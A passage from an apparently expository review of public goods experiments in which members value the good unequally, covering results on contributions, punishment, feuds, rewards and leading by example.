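Unlike a player with a return of 1.5, a player with a return of 0.75 saves money by holding back, so they may withdraw more readily. But their contributions are also a real sacrifice, and Glöckner and colleagues' finding suggests that their partners may therefore be more willing to cooperate in return. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the size of the shortfall in privileged groups is a poor guide to what players with a return of 0.75 will do.

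The best evidence that high-valuation players match others' contributions comes from the contribution tables that Fischbacher and colleagues used in Konstanz. Subjects with the high return of 0.5 gave about half a token less for each token less that the others gave on average. They had no later rounds to influence, so they could not have been giving less to pressure their partners. The evidence that players like these give less when others do is stronger than the evidence that privileged players do, although some of the matching in such tables is probably due to confusion.

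Why they do so is less clear. Each token they kept earned them half a token, so low contributions from others may have given them an excuse to save money rather than made them resentful. The tables also gave only the others' average, so we cannot tell from them whether high-valuation players react specifically to low-valuation partners.

The repeated games also don't settle whether high-valuation players withdraw because their low-valuation partners free-ride. Fisher and colleagues' test for a "poisoned well" was inconclusive. In Reuben and Riedl's later groups with returns of 0.75 and 0.5, high-valuation players gave slightly more than their partners, but the difference faded in the second half of the game. They may have been reacting to their partners, or they may have been learning that keeping tokens paid better.

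Separating these possibilities would require recording, before each round, what high-valuation players expected their partners to contribute. Reuben and Riedl, like Kölle, used partners' previous contributions, which cannot show whether a player expects little and matches it or is punishing partners for what they have already done. In a stronger test, the experimenter would ask players for their expectations and set their partners' contributions in advance, so that a decline common to all players could not be mistaken for a response to partners.

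## Whether mixed groups provide less in total than uniform groups

Experiments have found mixed groups giving more than uniform groups, less, and about the same, partly because the experimenters chose different uniform groups for comparison. A mixed group does not necessarily provide less when some of its members hold back, since a high-valuation player can hold back and still give more than an ordinary member would. The total also depends on what the low-valuation players do.

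### Which uniform group to compare with

In the earlier four-player example, two members have a return of 0.5 and two have a return of 0.3. This group should give more than a uniform group at 0.3, because two of its members lose less by giving, and less than a uniform group at 0.5. In both comparisons, the groups differ in how much they value the good as well as in how unequal their members are. A uniform group at 0.4 is a closer match, since a token contributed is worth 1.6 in total to either group.

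When nobody could punish, Reuben and Riedl's mixed groups, with one return of 0.75 and two of 0.5, gave more than twice as much as their uniform groups, where everyone had a return of 0.5. Fischbacher and colleagues kept the average return the same in both types of group, and ordinary contributions were about a fifth lower in the mixed groups. The higher average return in Reuben and Riedl's mixed groups probably doesn't fully explain their result, because an increase from 0.50 to 0.58 seems too small to double contributions. Chance may also have played a large part, because they had few groups.

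Matching the average return still leaves a problem with the comparison, because a mixed group can give less than a uniform group even if nobody reacts to anyone else. In van den Berg and colleagues' online experiment, contributions rose steeply with the return at first and then levelled off. Suppose that uniform groups give 40 percent of their endowment at a return of 0.4, 60 percent at 0.6 and 64 percent at 0.8. If players look only at their own return, a group split evenly between 0.4 and 0.8 would give 52 percent, 8 points less than the uniform group at 0.6.

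The Konstanz results could in principle come from such a curve, since people gave almost the same amount at a return of 0.4 in a uniform group as at 0.5 in a mixed one, and much less at 0.3. But van den Berg and colleagues found that contributions rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.5, so a curve that flattens this early would be surprising. Fisher and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the totals in their mixed groups with the average of uniform groups at both returns. The totals were close to that average.

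### What pooled studies can show

Zelmer's (2003) meta-analysis, *Linear Public Goods Experiments*, combined 27 studies covering 711 groups. It examined average group efficiency, or how close groups come to their highest possible earnings. Groups did better when the marginal return was higher, when members could communicate and when the same people stayed together. They did worse when members had unequal endowments.

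Zelmer does not list unequal returns among the significant factors. That is weak evidence that they make no difference, because few of the pooled groups had them. The 27 studies include Fisher and colleagues' experiment, but it contributes only ten mixed groups out of 711. The effect of the marginal return is more useful, because it confirms that a mixed group will tend to provide more than a uniform group with the low return and less than one with the high return.

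Later meta-analyses have addressed other questions. One pools linear games with unequal endowments. Another, *A single-project meta-analysis of multiple threshold public goods games* (Corazzini and Marini, 2025), pools four experiments on charitable giving in which donors could support several threshold goods.

### Unequal valuations and unequal productivity in Cologne

Kölle's experiment also included 15 uniform groups, in which all three members had a return of 0.5. The other groups differed from these in one member, who either valued the good three times as much or was three times as productive. The 138 students played ten rounds and then, to their surprise, another ten in which they could pay 1 token to take 3 from another member. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were:

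| | Uniform | Unequal valuations | Unequal productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group, no punishment | 9.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| Members with the ordinary return, no punishment | 9.5 | 6.4 | 12.6 |
| Whole group, with punishment | 16.5 | 12.8 | 18.9 |
| Members with the ordinary return, with punishment | 16.5 | 10.3 | 18.4 |

Kölle concludes that unequal valuations harm cooperation, but without punishment, groups with unequal valuations gave as much as uniform groups. The high-valuation member gave about 6.4 tokens more than a member of a uniform group, and the other two members together gave about 6.3 tokens less than two members of a uniform group. The harm is that having a member who profits by giving did not raise the group's total. If that member had given all 20 tokens and the other two had given as much as members of uniform groups, the average contribution would have been 13 tokens.

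This result is disappointing even though the comparison favored the groups with unequal valuations. Their average return was 0.83, while the uniform groups had the low return. Members of a uniform group with a return of 0.83 would probably have given considerably more than 9.6 tokens each.

The groups with unequal productivity contributed significantly more than those with unequal valuations. Contributions in the groups with unequal productivity showed no clear decline until the last round, while those in the other two types of group fell to low levels by the tenth round.

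Kölle also reports that groups with unequal valuations earned 69 percent of the highest possible total, compared with 83 percent for uniform groups. This gap reflects differences in what the groups earn without contributing, rather than less cooperation. If nobody gives, a uniform group still earns 67 percent of its maximum, because each member keeps 20 tokens and could earn at most 30, while a group with unequal valuations earns only 40 percent. Both types of group achieved about 48 percent of the possible gain from contributing.

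Reuben and Riedl's privileged groups in Amsterdam had the same returns as those in Cologne and gave a similar total, 26 tokens per round compared with 29. The uniform groups differed far more, giving 13 tokens in Amsterdam and 29 in Cologne. The comparison between mixed and uniform groups therefore came out differently in the two experiments mainly because of the uniform groups, and neither experiment had more than 15 of those.

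### What a contribution does to the other members

Kölle explains the contrast between valuation and productivity by how contributions affect other members' earnings. With unequal valuations, all three members earn 30 tokens if only the high-valuation member gives everything. If both partners then give everything too, the high-valuation member earns 90 and the partners still earn 30, so their contributions create inequality. With unequal productivity, the productive member earns 30 and the partners earn 50 each if only the productive member gives everything. If both partners then give everything too, all three earn 50, so their contributions remove the inequality.

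Partners who cared mainly about the group's total earnings would have given more with unequal valuations than with unequal productivity, because their tokens added three times as much to that total, but they gave half as much. This is good evidence that the distribution of earnings matters to people. Gratitude may also have contributed, since a token from the productive member earned each partner 1.5 tokens, compared with 0.5 from the high-valuation member. Kölle's design cannot separate a dislike of unequal earnings from a wish to repay a larger benefit.

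### Contributions once players could punish

The opportunity to punish raised contributions in every uniform group and in every group with unequal productivity, but lowered them in five of the 16 groups with unequal valuations. With punishment, groups with unequal valuations gave an average of 3.7 tokens less per member than uniform groups, a difference just short of significance at the 5 percent level (p = 0.053). Reuben and Riedl's later experiment, with returns of 0.75 and 0.5, produced nearly the same averages as this one, with about 13 tokens per member in mixed groups and 16 in uniform ones.

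Players responded to being punished in much the same way in all three types of group, but they punished at different rates. Members punished someone who gave less than they did in 57 percent of cases in uniform groups, 73 percent in groups with unequal productivity, and only 22 percent in groups with unequal valuations.

High-valuation players tolerated partners who gave less than they did, and mainly punished whichever of their two partners gave less. Low-valuation players sometimes punished players who gave more than they did, which could narrow the gap in earnings but gave the high-valuation member no reason to contribute. In Reuben and Riedl's mixed groups, high-valuation players punished as though everyone owed the same amount, so the results of the two experiments conflict on what these players try to enforce.

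The groups rank differently by earnings than by contributions because punishment destroys money. Members of uniform groups gave 7 tokens more on average once they could punish, but their earnings fell from 24.8 tokens per round to 23.4. In groups with unequal valuations, average earnings rose from 34.3 to 37.1, since members punished less and each extra token was worth 2.5 to the group instead of 1.5. These gains were spread very unevenly. The standard deviation of earnings within these groups rose from 11.4 to 18.6, while it fell in the other two types of group.

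Every group in Cologne played the first ten rounds without punishment, so the second ten also reflect whatever members had learned about one another. Otten and colleagues report more encouraging results from games with returns of 0.75 and 0.5, where even high-valuation players lose by giving. They asked people how members ought to contribute, then sorted them into groups that agreed or disagreed. They found that groups with unequal returns could cooperate despite disagreement when members could punish one another.

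### Farmers and an electric fence

The most favourable evidence for mixed groups comes from outside the university laboratory. Barr, Owens and Perera (2017), in *Collective action when public good returns are heterogeneous*, ran an experiment with 404 smallholder farmers in Sri Lanka, where elephants damage crops. Each farmer decided once whether to keep 400 rupees or contribute them to a public good, which the experimenters described as the upkeep of an electric fence around the village. Groups had 12 to 16 members.

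In uniform groups, each contribution paid every member 40, 60 or 80 rupees, depending on the group (returns of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20). In mixed groups, half the members received 40 rupees from each contribution and half received 80. The design includes uniform groups at the low, high and average returns of the mixed groups, which few other experiments have.

In mixed groups, 49.5 percent of farmers contributed, compared with 38.2 percent across all the uniform groups (p = 0.039). Both types of farmer contributed more often in mixed groups than in uniform groups with the same return, but the difference was significant only for those with the high return, and only at the 10 percent level. The size of a farmer's own return had no detectable effect on whether they contributed. If that is right, it matters little which of the three uniform groups is used for comparison.

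When Barr and colleagues adjusted for farmers' personal characteristics and their communities, the advantage of mixed groups shrank to about 6 percentage points. Adding household and farm characteristics reduced it to about 3 points, which was not significant. The experimenters also had to drop four sessions with poor attendance, three of them mixed. If communities where few people turn up are also less cooperative, dropping those sessions would have made mixed groups look better than they were.

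The farmers also decided only once, so they could not react to free-riding. Those in mixed groups knew that others had different returns but not how many did. The experiment therefore shows that unequal returns did not visibly discourage people at the outset, but not whether contributions would have collapsed over ten rounds.

Barr and colleagues also asked the farmers how many hours they would spend building a real fence. Farmers who had suffered more crop damage offered more time, as did those who depended more on farming. Villages where households differed more on these measures did not offer less. The answers are only a rough measure of willingness to contribute, because the question was hypothetical and almost half the farmers chose the highest option, more than 20 hours. Still, Barr and colleagues found no sign with either method that such differences reduce contributions, and they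 conclude that unequal returns do not explain why farming communities struggle to provide public goods. They also cite an early experiment by Marwell and Ames (1981) in which groups with unequal returns gave more on average.

### When inequality helps a group

Groups whose members differ in endowment and productivity provide a further comparison. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, worked out when members can sustain full contributions if they play for an uncertain number of rounds. A player who stops giving saves tokens now but risks losing the partners' contributions later. If *δ* is the probability of another round, full contributions can last only if, for every player,

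*δ × benefit per round from the others' contributions ≥ saving from giving nothing this round*

In their experiment, pairs of players had 100 tokens between them. In some pairs, the experimenters multiplied one player's contributions by 1.9 and the other's by 1.3, then divided the result equally. The less productive player gets back 0.65 for each token contributed, and so gains 0.35 by keeping it. If each player has 50 tokens, this player gains 17.5 by giving nothing but could lose 47.5 per round, so *δ* must be at least 0.37.

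If the more productive player has 75 tokens and the other has 25, both have enough reason to keep giving once *δ* reaches 0.23. If the endowments are swapped, the less productive player saves 26.25 tokens per round by giving nothing and stands to lose only 23.75 per round, so no value of *δ* is high enough. Inequality can thus make full contributions easier or harder to sustain, depending on who has more tokens. As the theory predicts, Hauser and colleagues found that pairs generated the largest surplus, or gain over their initial endowments, when the more productive player was also the richer one.

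Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, extended this result to larger groups and to threshold games. They ran 16 treatments with more than 1,600 participants in Beijing, in groups of two or four. In the linear games for pairs, players gave about 70 percent of their endowments when they were equal in every way, when only productivity differed, and when the richer player was more productive. They gave about 55 percent when the richer player was less productive.

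Giving larger endowments to more productive players again produced the largest surplus, both in pairs and in groups of four. In groups of four, people gave a similar share of their endowments across treatments, so the surplus was larger because more of the tokens came from productive players, not because people cooperated more.

In the threshold games, every member received a fixed reward if contributions, adjusted for productivity, reached half the highest possible total. Unequal endowments lowered the surplus even when the richer players were more productive, but unequal productivity alone did not. Pairs with unequal endowments missed the threshold especially often in the early rounds. Wang and colleagues attribute this to different views of what is fair, since some players may favour contributing equal amounts and others equal shares of their endowments.

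This study varied endowments and productivity, but all members of a group received the same reward from the good. The results therefore do not show whether unequal valuations raise or lower the total provided. Hauser and colleagues' model allows players to benefit unequally from the good, but their experiment did not test this either.

The condition for lasting contributions nevertheless suggests that full contributions are harder to sustain in groups with unequal valuations. In a uniform group of four with 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, a player saves 12 tokens by giving nothing and stands to lose 24 per round, so *δ* must be at least 0.5. In the four-player example with returns of 0.5 and 0.3, a low-valuation player saves 14 tokens and stands to lose 18 per round, so *δ* must be at least 0.78. Both groups have the same average return, but full contributions can last only if the members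 with the weakest incentive keep giving.

The group can reduce the problem by asking less of its low-valuation members. If they give 8.6 tokens each and the high-valuation members give 20, everyone earns the same and the required *δ* falls to about 0.54, but the total in the group account falls from 80 tokens to 57. On this reasoning, a mixed group may have to choose between a smaller total and a less stable one. The calculation assumes that players care only about money and that the game has no known last round, though most of the experiments on unequal valuations had one.

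### Who pays when the good needs a minimum total

In a threshold game, even a low-valuation player can gain by contributing. In Baranski and colleagues' mixed groups, four players had 30 points each and needed to contribute 60 in total to provide a good worth 60 points to two of them and 30 to the other two. If the other three have given a total of 50 points, a low-valuation player who adds the last 10 receives a benefit worth 30. Any contribution beyond the 60 is wasted.

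Dividing the cost is difficult because these four players can raise exactly 60 in 19,871 ways using whole points, and in none of them could a player earn more by changing only their own contribution. It is also stable for nobody to contribute, because no player can reach 60 alone with 30 points. Players have a self-interested reason to contribute if their contribution is needed, but self-interest does not determine how much each should contribute.

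Suppose the high-valuation members believe in equal contributions and give 15 points each, while the low-valuation members believe in equal earnings and give nothing. The group then raises 30 points, which is below the threshold, so it gets none of the good. In a linear game, the same disagreement would only reduce the amount provided. If each type instead follows the rule that favours the other, the group raises 90 points and wastes 30.

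A high-valuation player can also be in a weaker bargaining position in a threshold game. Someone who values the good at more than its whole cost, and can afford it, has reason to pay for it alone if the others refuse. The others may count on this and give nothing. But if they overestimate how much that player is willing to pay, no one gets the good.

The choice of uniform group also affects this comparison, because across threshold experiments players have given more when the good's total value was high relative to the amount needed. In Baranski and colleagues' mixed groups, the good was worth 180 points in total, so the closest match would be a uniform group in which it was worth 45 points to each member.

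There is little evidence on whether groups miss the threshold more often when their members value the good differently. The disagreement among Baranski and colleagues' players suggests that they might, but Wang, Couto and colleagues, in their 2023 survey, describe the effect of unequal shares of the good as apparently neutral. Players may be able to settle on a division after a few rounds, particularly if they can see what each member gives.

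| How members differ | Linear game | Threshold game |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation of the good | Mixed results: lower giving than at the same average return in Konstanz, no clear harm in Sri Lanka, and lower giving with punishment in Amsterdam and Cologne | More disagreement about who should pay; effect on the total unclear |
| Productivity | Higher and steadier giving in Kölle's groups; little change in Wang and colleagues' pairs | Little change in pairs |
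| Endowment | Usually lower giving | Lower surplus in pairs |
| Endowment and productivity, with richer members more productive | Largest surplus | Lower surplus than in equal groups |
| Endowment and productivity, with richer members less productive | Smallest surplus in pairs | Lower surplus than in equal groups |

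## Whether punishment and reward restore contributions

High-valuation players who hold back to discipline free-riders also hurt any partner who has contributed. Many experimenters therefore add a second stage to each round, in which players can pay to take money from particular members of their group. In the version that Reuben and Riedl used, players first see what each member contributed. They can then assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the others. A point costs the punisher one token and the target three, so a player's earnings become

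*earningsᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + mᵢ × G − 3 × (points received) − (points assigned)*

At the end of the round players learn how many points they received, but not who assigned them.

### Why punishment can raise giving

In a uniform group of three with a return of 0.5, a player who keeps all 20 tokens earns 10 more than by contributing them. If both partners then assign two punishment points each, the free-rider loses 12 tokens and would have done better to contribute everything. Each partner pays 2 tokens to punish and gains 10 in the next round if the free-rider then contributes all 20. Once everyone contributes, nobody needs to punish, so the threat costs nothing.

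Players who care only about money should not punish in a game with a known last round, by the same backward reasoning that predicts no contributions. Even players who expect punishment to raise contributions would rather let a partner pay for it.

In practice many people punish, and economists often attribute this to a wish to repay unkind behaviour or a dislike of unequal earnings. In a uniform group both motives lead people to punish the same member, since the one who gives least also earns most. Each punishment point narrows the earnings gap between a poorer punisher and a richer target by two tokens.

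The motives lead to different punishments in a privileged group, where the high-valuation player is usually both the biggest contributor and the richest member. If this player punishes a free-riding partner, each punishment point widens the gap in their earnings by two tokens, and so does each extra token the partner contributes as a result. A dislike of unequal earnings therefore gives the high-valuation player no reason to punish free-riders, but it gives low-valuation players some reason to punish the biggest contributor.

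### More giving, but not much more money

Reuben and Riedl ran the punishment version with six uniform groups and six privileged ones, using the same returns as in their groups without punishment. The averages per round, in tokens, were:

| | Uniform, no punishment | Uniform, with punishment | Privileged, no punishment | Privileged, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group gives | 12.63 | 47.19 | 26.04 | 37.08 |
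| High-valuation player gives | – | – | 17.03 | 18.43 |
| Each low-valuation player gives | 4.21 | 15.73 | 4.50 | 9.32 |
| High-valuation player earns | – | – | 42.01 | 52.38 |
| Each low-valuation player earns | 22.10 | 23.67 | 28.51 | 24.18 |

Punishment raised total giving by about 35 tokens in uniform groups and 11 in privileged groups. All three members gave everything in 35.5 percent of rounds in the uniform groups and 6.7 percent in the privileged groups. With punishment, the privileged groups gave less in total than the uniform groups. This difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between the low-valuation players in the two types of group was.

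Earnings rose much less than contributions. Without the costs of punishment, the extra contributions in uniform groups would have raised average earnings from 22.1 tokens to about 27.9. Punishment used up about 4.2 of that 5.8-token gain, and the remaining gain was not statistically significant. In privileged groups, the extra contributions were worth about 5.5 tokens per member, and punishment used up about 5.0.

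The high-valuation players received nearly all the benefit. They gained about 15 tokens per round from the extra giving and lost about 5 by punishing and being punished. Each low-valuation player gave 4.8 tokens more, got back 5.5 from the group account, and also lost about 5 through punishment. They ended up significantly poorer than low-valuation players in groups without punishment. The average standard deviation of earnings within privileged groups doubled, from 11.6 to 23.7.

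These averages may understate what punishment can achieve over a longer game, because players punished less as the rounds went on. In the last five rounds, members of uniform groups earned 24.9 tokens with punishment and 21.1 without, a significant difference. Members of privileged groups earned 36.2 with punishment and 31.3 without, but this difference was only marginally significant.

### Why low-valuation players gave so little

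Reuben and Riedl identify two causes. One is that high-valuation players punished their partners largely regardless of how little they had given. They assigned an average of 0.84 punishment points per partner per round, compared with 0.51 for low-valuation players, but the number did not depend on whether the target had given less than the punisher or the other partner. They clearly punished less only when everyone had given everything. A low-valuation player who raised their contribution from 5 tokens to 10 would therefore lose 2.5 tokens and could expect no fewer punishment points.

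Low-valuation players in privileged groups punished people who had given less than they themselves had about as severely as members of uniform groups did. Unlike members of uniform groups, however, they did not punish a partner less for having given more than the third member. They also tended to punish the high-valuation player simply for having the high return, especially in the early rounds.

The other cause is that low-valuation players responded weakly to punishment. A player in a uniform group who gave nothing and was punished typically gave about 10 tokens more in the next round, while a low-valuation player in a privileged group gave only about 5 more. Both came out half a token ahead for each token they kept, so the immediate cost of contributing does not easily explain the difference. Reuben and Riedl suggest that people change their behaviour when they feel they deserved the punishment,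 and that low-valuation players may have felt they did not.

The weak response may be partly due to the arbitrary punishment, since players have little reason to give more if doing so does not protect them. Players also could not be sure whether a punishment point came from the high-valuation member or the other low-valuation member, so the experiment cannot show how much the punisher's identity mattered.

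Neither cause explains the first-round gap, when nobody had yet been punished. Low-valuation players gave 6.5 tokens in privileged groups, compared with 12.8 in uniform groups, a difference about as large as the average over the whole game. They may have expected less punishment or thought they owed less, and later punishment then failed to change this.

The finding about high-valuation players also depends on only six people, and if they followed different rules from one another, their average behavior could show no rule. Kölle's 16 high-valuation players did discriminate between their partners, yet punishment still increased contributions by less in their groups than in uniform ones.

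### Feuds

In all these experiments, punished players could not retaliate within the same round. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflicts and feuds*, allowed players to punish back. Punishment was much more likely to provoke retaliation and start a feud when members had different returns (about three times as likely, according to a later paper by two of the same economists). The possibility of feuds sustained contributions, but fighting them cost players the entire gain in earnings.

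One would expect this if players disagree about fair shares. A low-valuation player who gives 5 tokens because that would equalise earnings may see a fine from a high-valuation partner as unprovoked. A free-rider in a group whose members all value the good equally has less reason to resent a fine.

The later paper, Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020), *Covenants before the swords*, shows in more detail how feuds develop. Its 18 groups of four first played ten rounds with punishment and no communication. Two members of each group had a return of 0.6, which they had earned by doing better than the others at encoding words, and two had 0.3. After seeing the contributions, players could punish one another, see who had punished whom, and punish again, until a stage passed without punishment. By paying a flat fee of one token, a player could take as much as they liked from anyone for the rest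 of the round, down to zero.

Koch and colleagues count a feud when one player punishes another, the target retaliates, and the first player punishes again. They also count cases where the early punishments were so heavy that nothing was left to take. Half the groups had at least one feud, and there were 29 feuds in total.

Players gave an average of 11.9 of their 20 tokens, which would have earned them 29.6 per round if nobody had punished. They earned 24.3, compared with the 20 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Punishment destroyed more than half of what the group gained by contributing. It also did little to establish how much each player should give, since groups followed no consistent contribution rule 87 percent of the time. But the experiment did not include groups that could neither punish nor talk, so it does not show how much players would have given without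 the threat of punishment.

Koch and colleagues think many feuds begin because players use punishment to communicate without knowing which norm their partners hold. Such feuds might be avoidable even if the players never fully agree.

Retaliation can limit the benefits of punishment in uniform groups too. Engelmann and Nikiforakis found that punishment raised earnings when its targets could not retaliate, but when they could, earnings did not grow over time relative to groups without punishment.

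### Paying contributors instead of fining free-riders

In *Carrots and sticks*, Chen (2022) compared punishment with reward in groups whose members had different returns, all below 1. Every member could pay to reduce another's earnings in some sessions and to increase them in others. Reward raised both contributions and the group's efficiency, while punishment raised neither.

According to Chen, reward worked because both high- and low-valuation players were happy to reward people who cooperated. Punishment failed because high-valuation players punished people who had contributed (antisocial punishment) and low-valuation players refrained from punishing one another.

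The high-valuation players' behaviour resembles the poorly aimed punishment in Reuben and Riedl's privileged groups. The leniency among low-valuation players fits those results less well, because Reuben and Riedl's low-valuation players punished anyone who gave less than they did, and that person was rarely the high-valuation member.

A dislike of unequal earnings gives a high-valuation player a better reason to reward than to punish. Suppose such a player is well ahead of two partners and can pay one token to give a partner three. The reward shrinks the player's lead over that partner by four tokens and over the other by one. In Fehr and Schmidt's function, this is worth the cost if *β*, the dislike of being ahead, is above 0.4. Paying one token to take three from a partner increases the total lead, so no value of *β* makes it worthwhile. A dislike of unequal earnings cannot fully explain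 Chen's result, because low-valuation players also rewarded others, even though paying for a reward usually puts them further behind.

In the part of Gangadharan and colleagues' experiment without communication, however, the opportunity to reward others did not prevent the usual decline in contributions. Groups of six played 20 rounds in which players could pay half a token to give someone else one and a half. Contributions averaged 7.0 of 20 tokens in ten groups with returns of 0.4 and 0.2, and 5.4 in eight groups where everyone had a return of 0.3, but the difference was not significant. Since every group could use rewards, players might have given even less without them, so the result does not directly contradict Chen's.

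Higher earnings are also a less reliable sign of cooperation when players can reward one another. At Gangadharan and colleagues' rates, if two players give each other 10 reward points, each pays 5 tokens and receives 15, gaining 10 without contributing anything to the public good. The experimenters changed players' identifying numbers every round to make such deals harder. Chen's result is more persuasive because both contributions and efficiency rose.

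The exchange rate matters for the same reason. Gangadharan and colleagues cite Sutter and others (2010), who found that in uniform groups, rewards that tripled in value when transferred promoted cooperation better than plain transfers did. Outside the laboratory, a cash payment does not grow when it changes hands. Rewards must also be paid as long as people keep contributing, whereas a successful threat of punishment costs little.

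### How much depends on the rest of the game

Most punishment experiments compare a handful of conditions and hold everything else fixed. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once. They recruited 7,100 people online and sampled 360 conditions, with groups of 2 to 20 members, games of 1 to 30 rounds and returns from 0.06 to 0.7. They ran each design in two versions that differed only in whether players could punish.

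To compare earnings across such different games, Alsobay and colleagues used a measure called normalized efficiency:

*(actual earnings − earnings if nobody gives) / (earnings if everybody gives everything − earnings if nobody gives)*

On this measure, Reuben and Riedl's uniform groups improved from about 0.21 to 0.37 with punishment, and their privileged groups from 0.43 to 0.45.

In Alsobay and colleagues' first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave with 20 new designs, contributions rose from 74 to 82 percent and efficiency fell from 0.72 to 0.68, although the fall in efficiency was just short of significance. One likely reason these results differ from those in Amsterdam is that these players already gave nearly three-quarters of their money without punishment, while Reuben and Riedl's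 uniform groups gave about a fifth. When there is little free-riding to eliminate, the cost of punishing more easily exceeds the benefit.

Results for individual designs differed widely from the averages. In the second wave, where 8 to 12 groups played each condition, punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. These extremes probably exaggerate the true range, since the highest and lowest of 20 noisy estimates are partly due to chance. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that real differences between designs account for a little over a third of the variation.

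The differences were nevertheless partly predictable. A statistical model fitted to the first wave explained about half the variation in earnings under punishment in the second wave. None of the 553 human forecasters predicted better than the model, and the academics among them were no more accurate than members of the public.

Whether players could communicate was by far the most useful predictor of the outcome, and punishment worked better when they could. Longer games made punishment more effective only if players could talk. Punishment also worked better when players could reward one another. Experimenters have extensively studied the ratio between what a punishment costs the punisher and what it takes from the punished player, but this ratio barely improved the predictions.

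Group members in this study all had the same return, so it does not show how differences in valuation would change the results. But Reuben and Riedl's groups could not talk, and neither could Koch and colleagues' groups in the rounds with the most feuds. The lack of communication, as well as unequal returns, may therefore have contributed to their disappointing earnings.

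## Whether leading by example, talk and binding agreements restore contributions

Players who can only punish have to guess how much their partners think each member should contribute. Groups may do better if one member gives first and the others see how much, if members can talk before they decide, or if they can commit to a rule. Economists have tested all three in groups whose members gain unequally from the good.

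### Leaders in mixed groups

Yu and Kocher (2020), in *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, had 236 students in Munich play ten rounds in fixed groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round. Two members of each group had a return of 0.8 and two had 0.4, and everyone knew this. After each round, players saw every member's type, contribution and earnings.

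In 12 groups, all four members gave at the same time. In 11 groups, the computer picked one of the two high-valuation members each round to give first, and in another 12 it picked one of the low-valuation members. The other three saw the leader's contribution before choosing their own. In the last 24 groups, anyone could volunteer to lead, and the computer drew one name if several did. Average contributions per round were:

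| | Leader | Other high-valuation members | Other low-valuation members | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives at once | – | 10.23 | 4.16 | 7.20 |
| Imposed high-valuation leader | 13.20 | 11.50 | 5.99 | 9.17 |
| Imposed low-valuation leader | 7.06 | 10.25 | 5.27 | 8.21 |
| Volunteer high-valuation leader | 14.41 | 11.71 | 5.18 | 9.12 |
| Volunteer low-valuation leader | 14.52 | 11.64 | 6.90 | 11.18 |
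| Nobody volunteers | – | 6.33 | 2.89 | 4.61 |

Neither kind of imposed leader raised average giving significantly, and the increase was only marginally significant when the two were pooled. Imposed leaders roughly halved the decline in contributions, which was about 0.75 tokens per round when everyone gave at once. Average giving with high-valuation leaders was 27 percent above the baseline, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect with only 11 or 12 groups per condition.

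Leaders who volunteered set better examples than imposed leaders, especially low-valuation volunteers, who gave twice as much as imposed leaders of the same type. But about two-thirds of the increase in contributions in groups with these volunteers came from the leader's own tokens. High-valuation followers gave less than the low-valuation volunteer who had gone first, although they lost only 0.2 on each token they contributed and the leader lost 0.6.

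Yu and Kocher conclude that followers exploit volunteers more than they exploit imposed leaders. When the leader had a low valuation, followers gave on average 1.5 tokens more than the leader if the leader was imposed, but 4.5 tokens less if the leader had volunteered. The difference arose because volunteers gave more than imposed leaders, and followers, although they gave no less, did not match the increase.

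When nobody volunteered to lead, groups contributed much less than those that never had the option. Players may have been discouraged to learn that no one would go first. Also, 25 of the 62 rounds without a leader were the ninth or tenth, when contributions are usually low anyway. Over all rounds, the groups that could choose a leader contributed an average of 8.38 tokens, not significantly more than the baseline.

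### Why so few players volunteer

Suppose a leader with return *m* gives one more token, and the three followers respond by giving *R* more tokens between them. The leader's earnings change by

*m × (1 + R) − 1*

A leader with a return of 0.8 gains from contributing if *R*, the total extra amount followers give per token from the leader, is above 0.25. A leader with a return of 0.4 gains only if *R* is above 1.5. When the computer imposed a high-valuation leader, the other high-valuation member gave about 0.61 more for each extra token from the leader, and each low-valuation member gave 0.16 more. *R* was therefore about 0.92, and the leader gained roughly 0.54 per token. For imposed low-valuation leaders, *R* was about 1.28, so they lost roughly 0.09 per token. Yu and Kocher's direct estimates from leaders' earnings are almost the same, a gain of 0.51 and a loss of 0.08.

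High-valuation players earned more when they set a good example than when nobody did, yet they volunteered to lead only 39 percent of the time. Low-valuation players volunteered 23 percent of the time, and less often as the game went on. One reason for the high-valuation players' reluctance is that leading is itself a public good, and they earned even more when someone else led. Average contributions imply that a high-valuation volunteer earned about 35 tokens per round, compared with 28 when nobody led. The other high-valuation member of that group earned about 37, and high-valuation members earned about 44 when a low-valuation partner led.

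The low-valuation volunteer who made those earnings of 44 possible took home about 23, slightly less than when nobody led.

High-valuation leaders may also have underestimated their influence. When the computer imposed these leaders, the first leader gave an average of 17.8 tokens in groups that went on to do well and 7.8 in the others. First leaders who gave more also expected more from their followers. Yu and Kocher infer that raising leaders' expectations would raise contributions. However, they asked for these expectations after the leaders had chosen their contributions, so some leaders may have been justifying their choice.

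Followers responded most to leaders of their own type. Low-valuation players barely followed high-valuation leaders, but high-valuation players followed low-valuation leaders about as closely as low-valuation players did. Yu and Kocher attribute this to each type favouring the contribution norm that suits it.

The experiment included no uniform groups, so it is less certain that unequal returns are why leadership had so little effect. Gächter and Renner (2014), in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, studied groups in which everyone had a return of 0.4. Leaders strongly influenced what followers expected of one another in the first round. In later rounds, followers' expectations depended more on what other followers had done earlier than on what the leader was currently doing, so a leader who started low could do little to reverse the effect. Yu and Kocher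 report that these uniform groups also did not give significantly more with a leader than without one.

### Showing that the good is valuable

Followers may feel they ought to match a leader's contribution, or they may take it as evidence that the good is worth paying for. In Munich everyone knew all the returns, so leaders had nothing to reveal about the good's value. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, separated the two influences by varying who knew what the good was worth.

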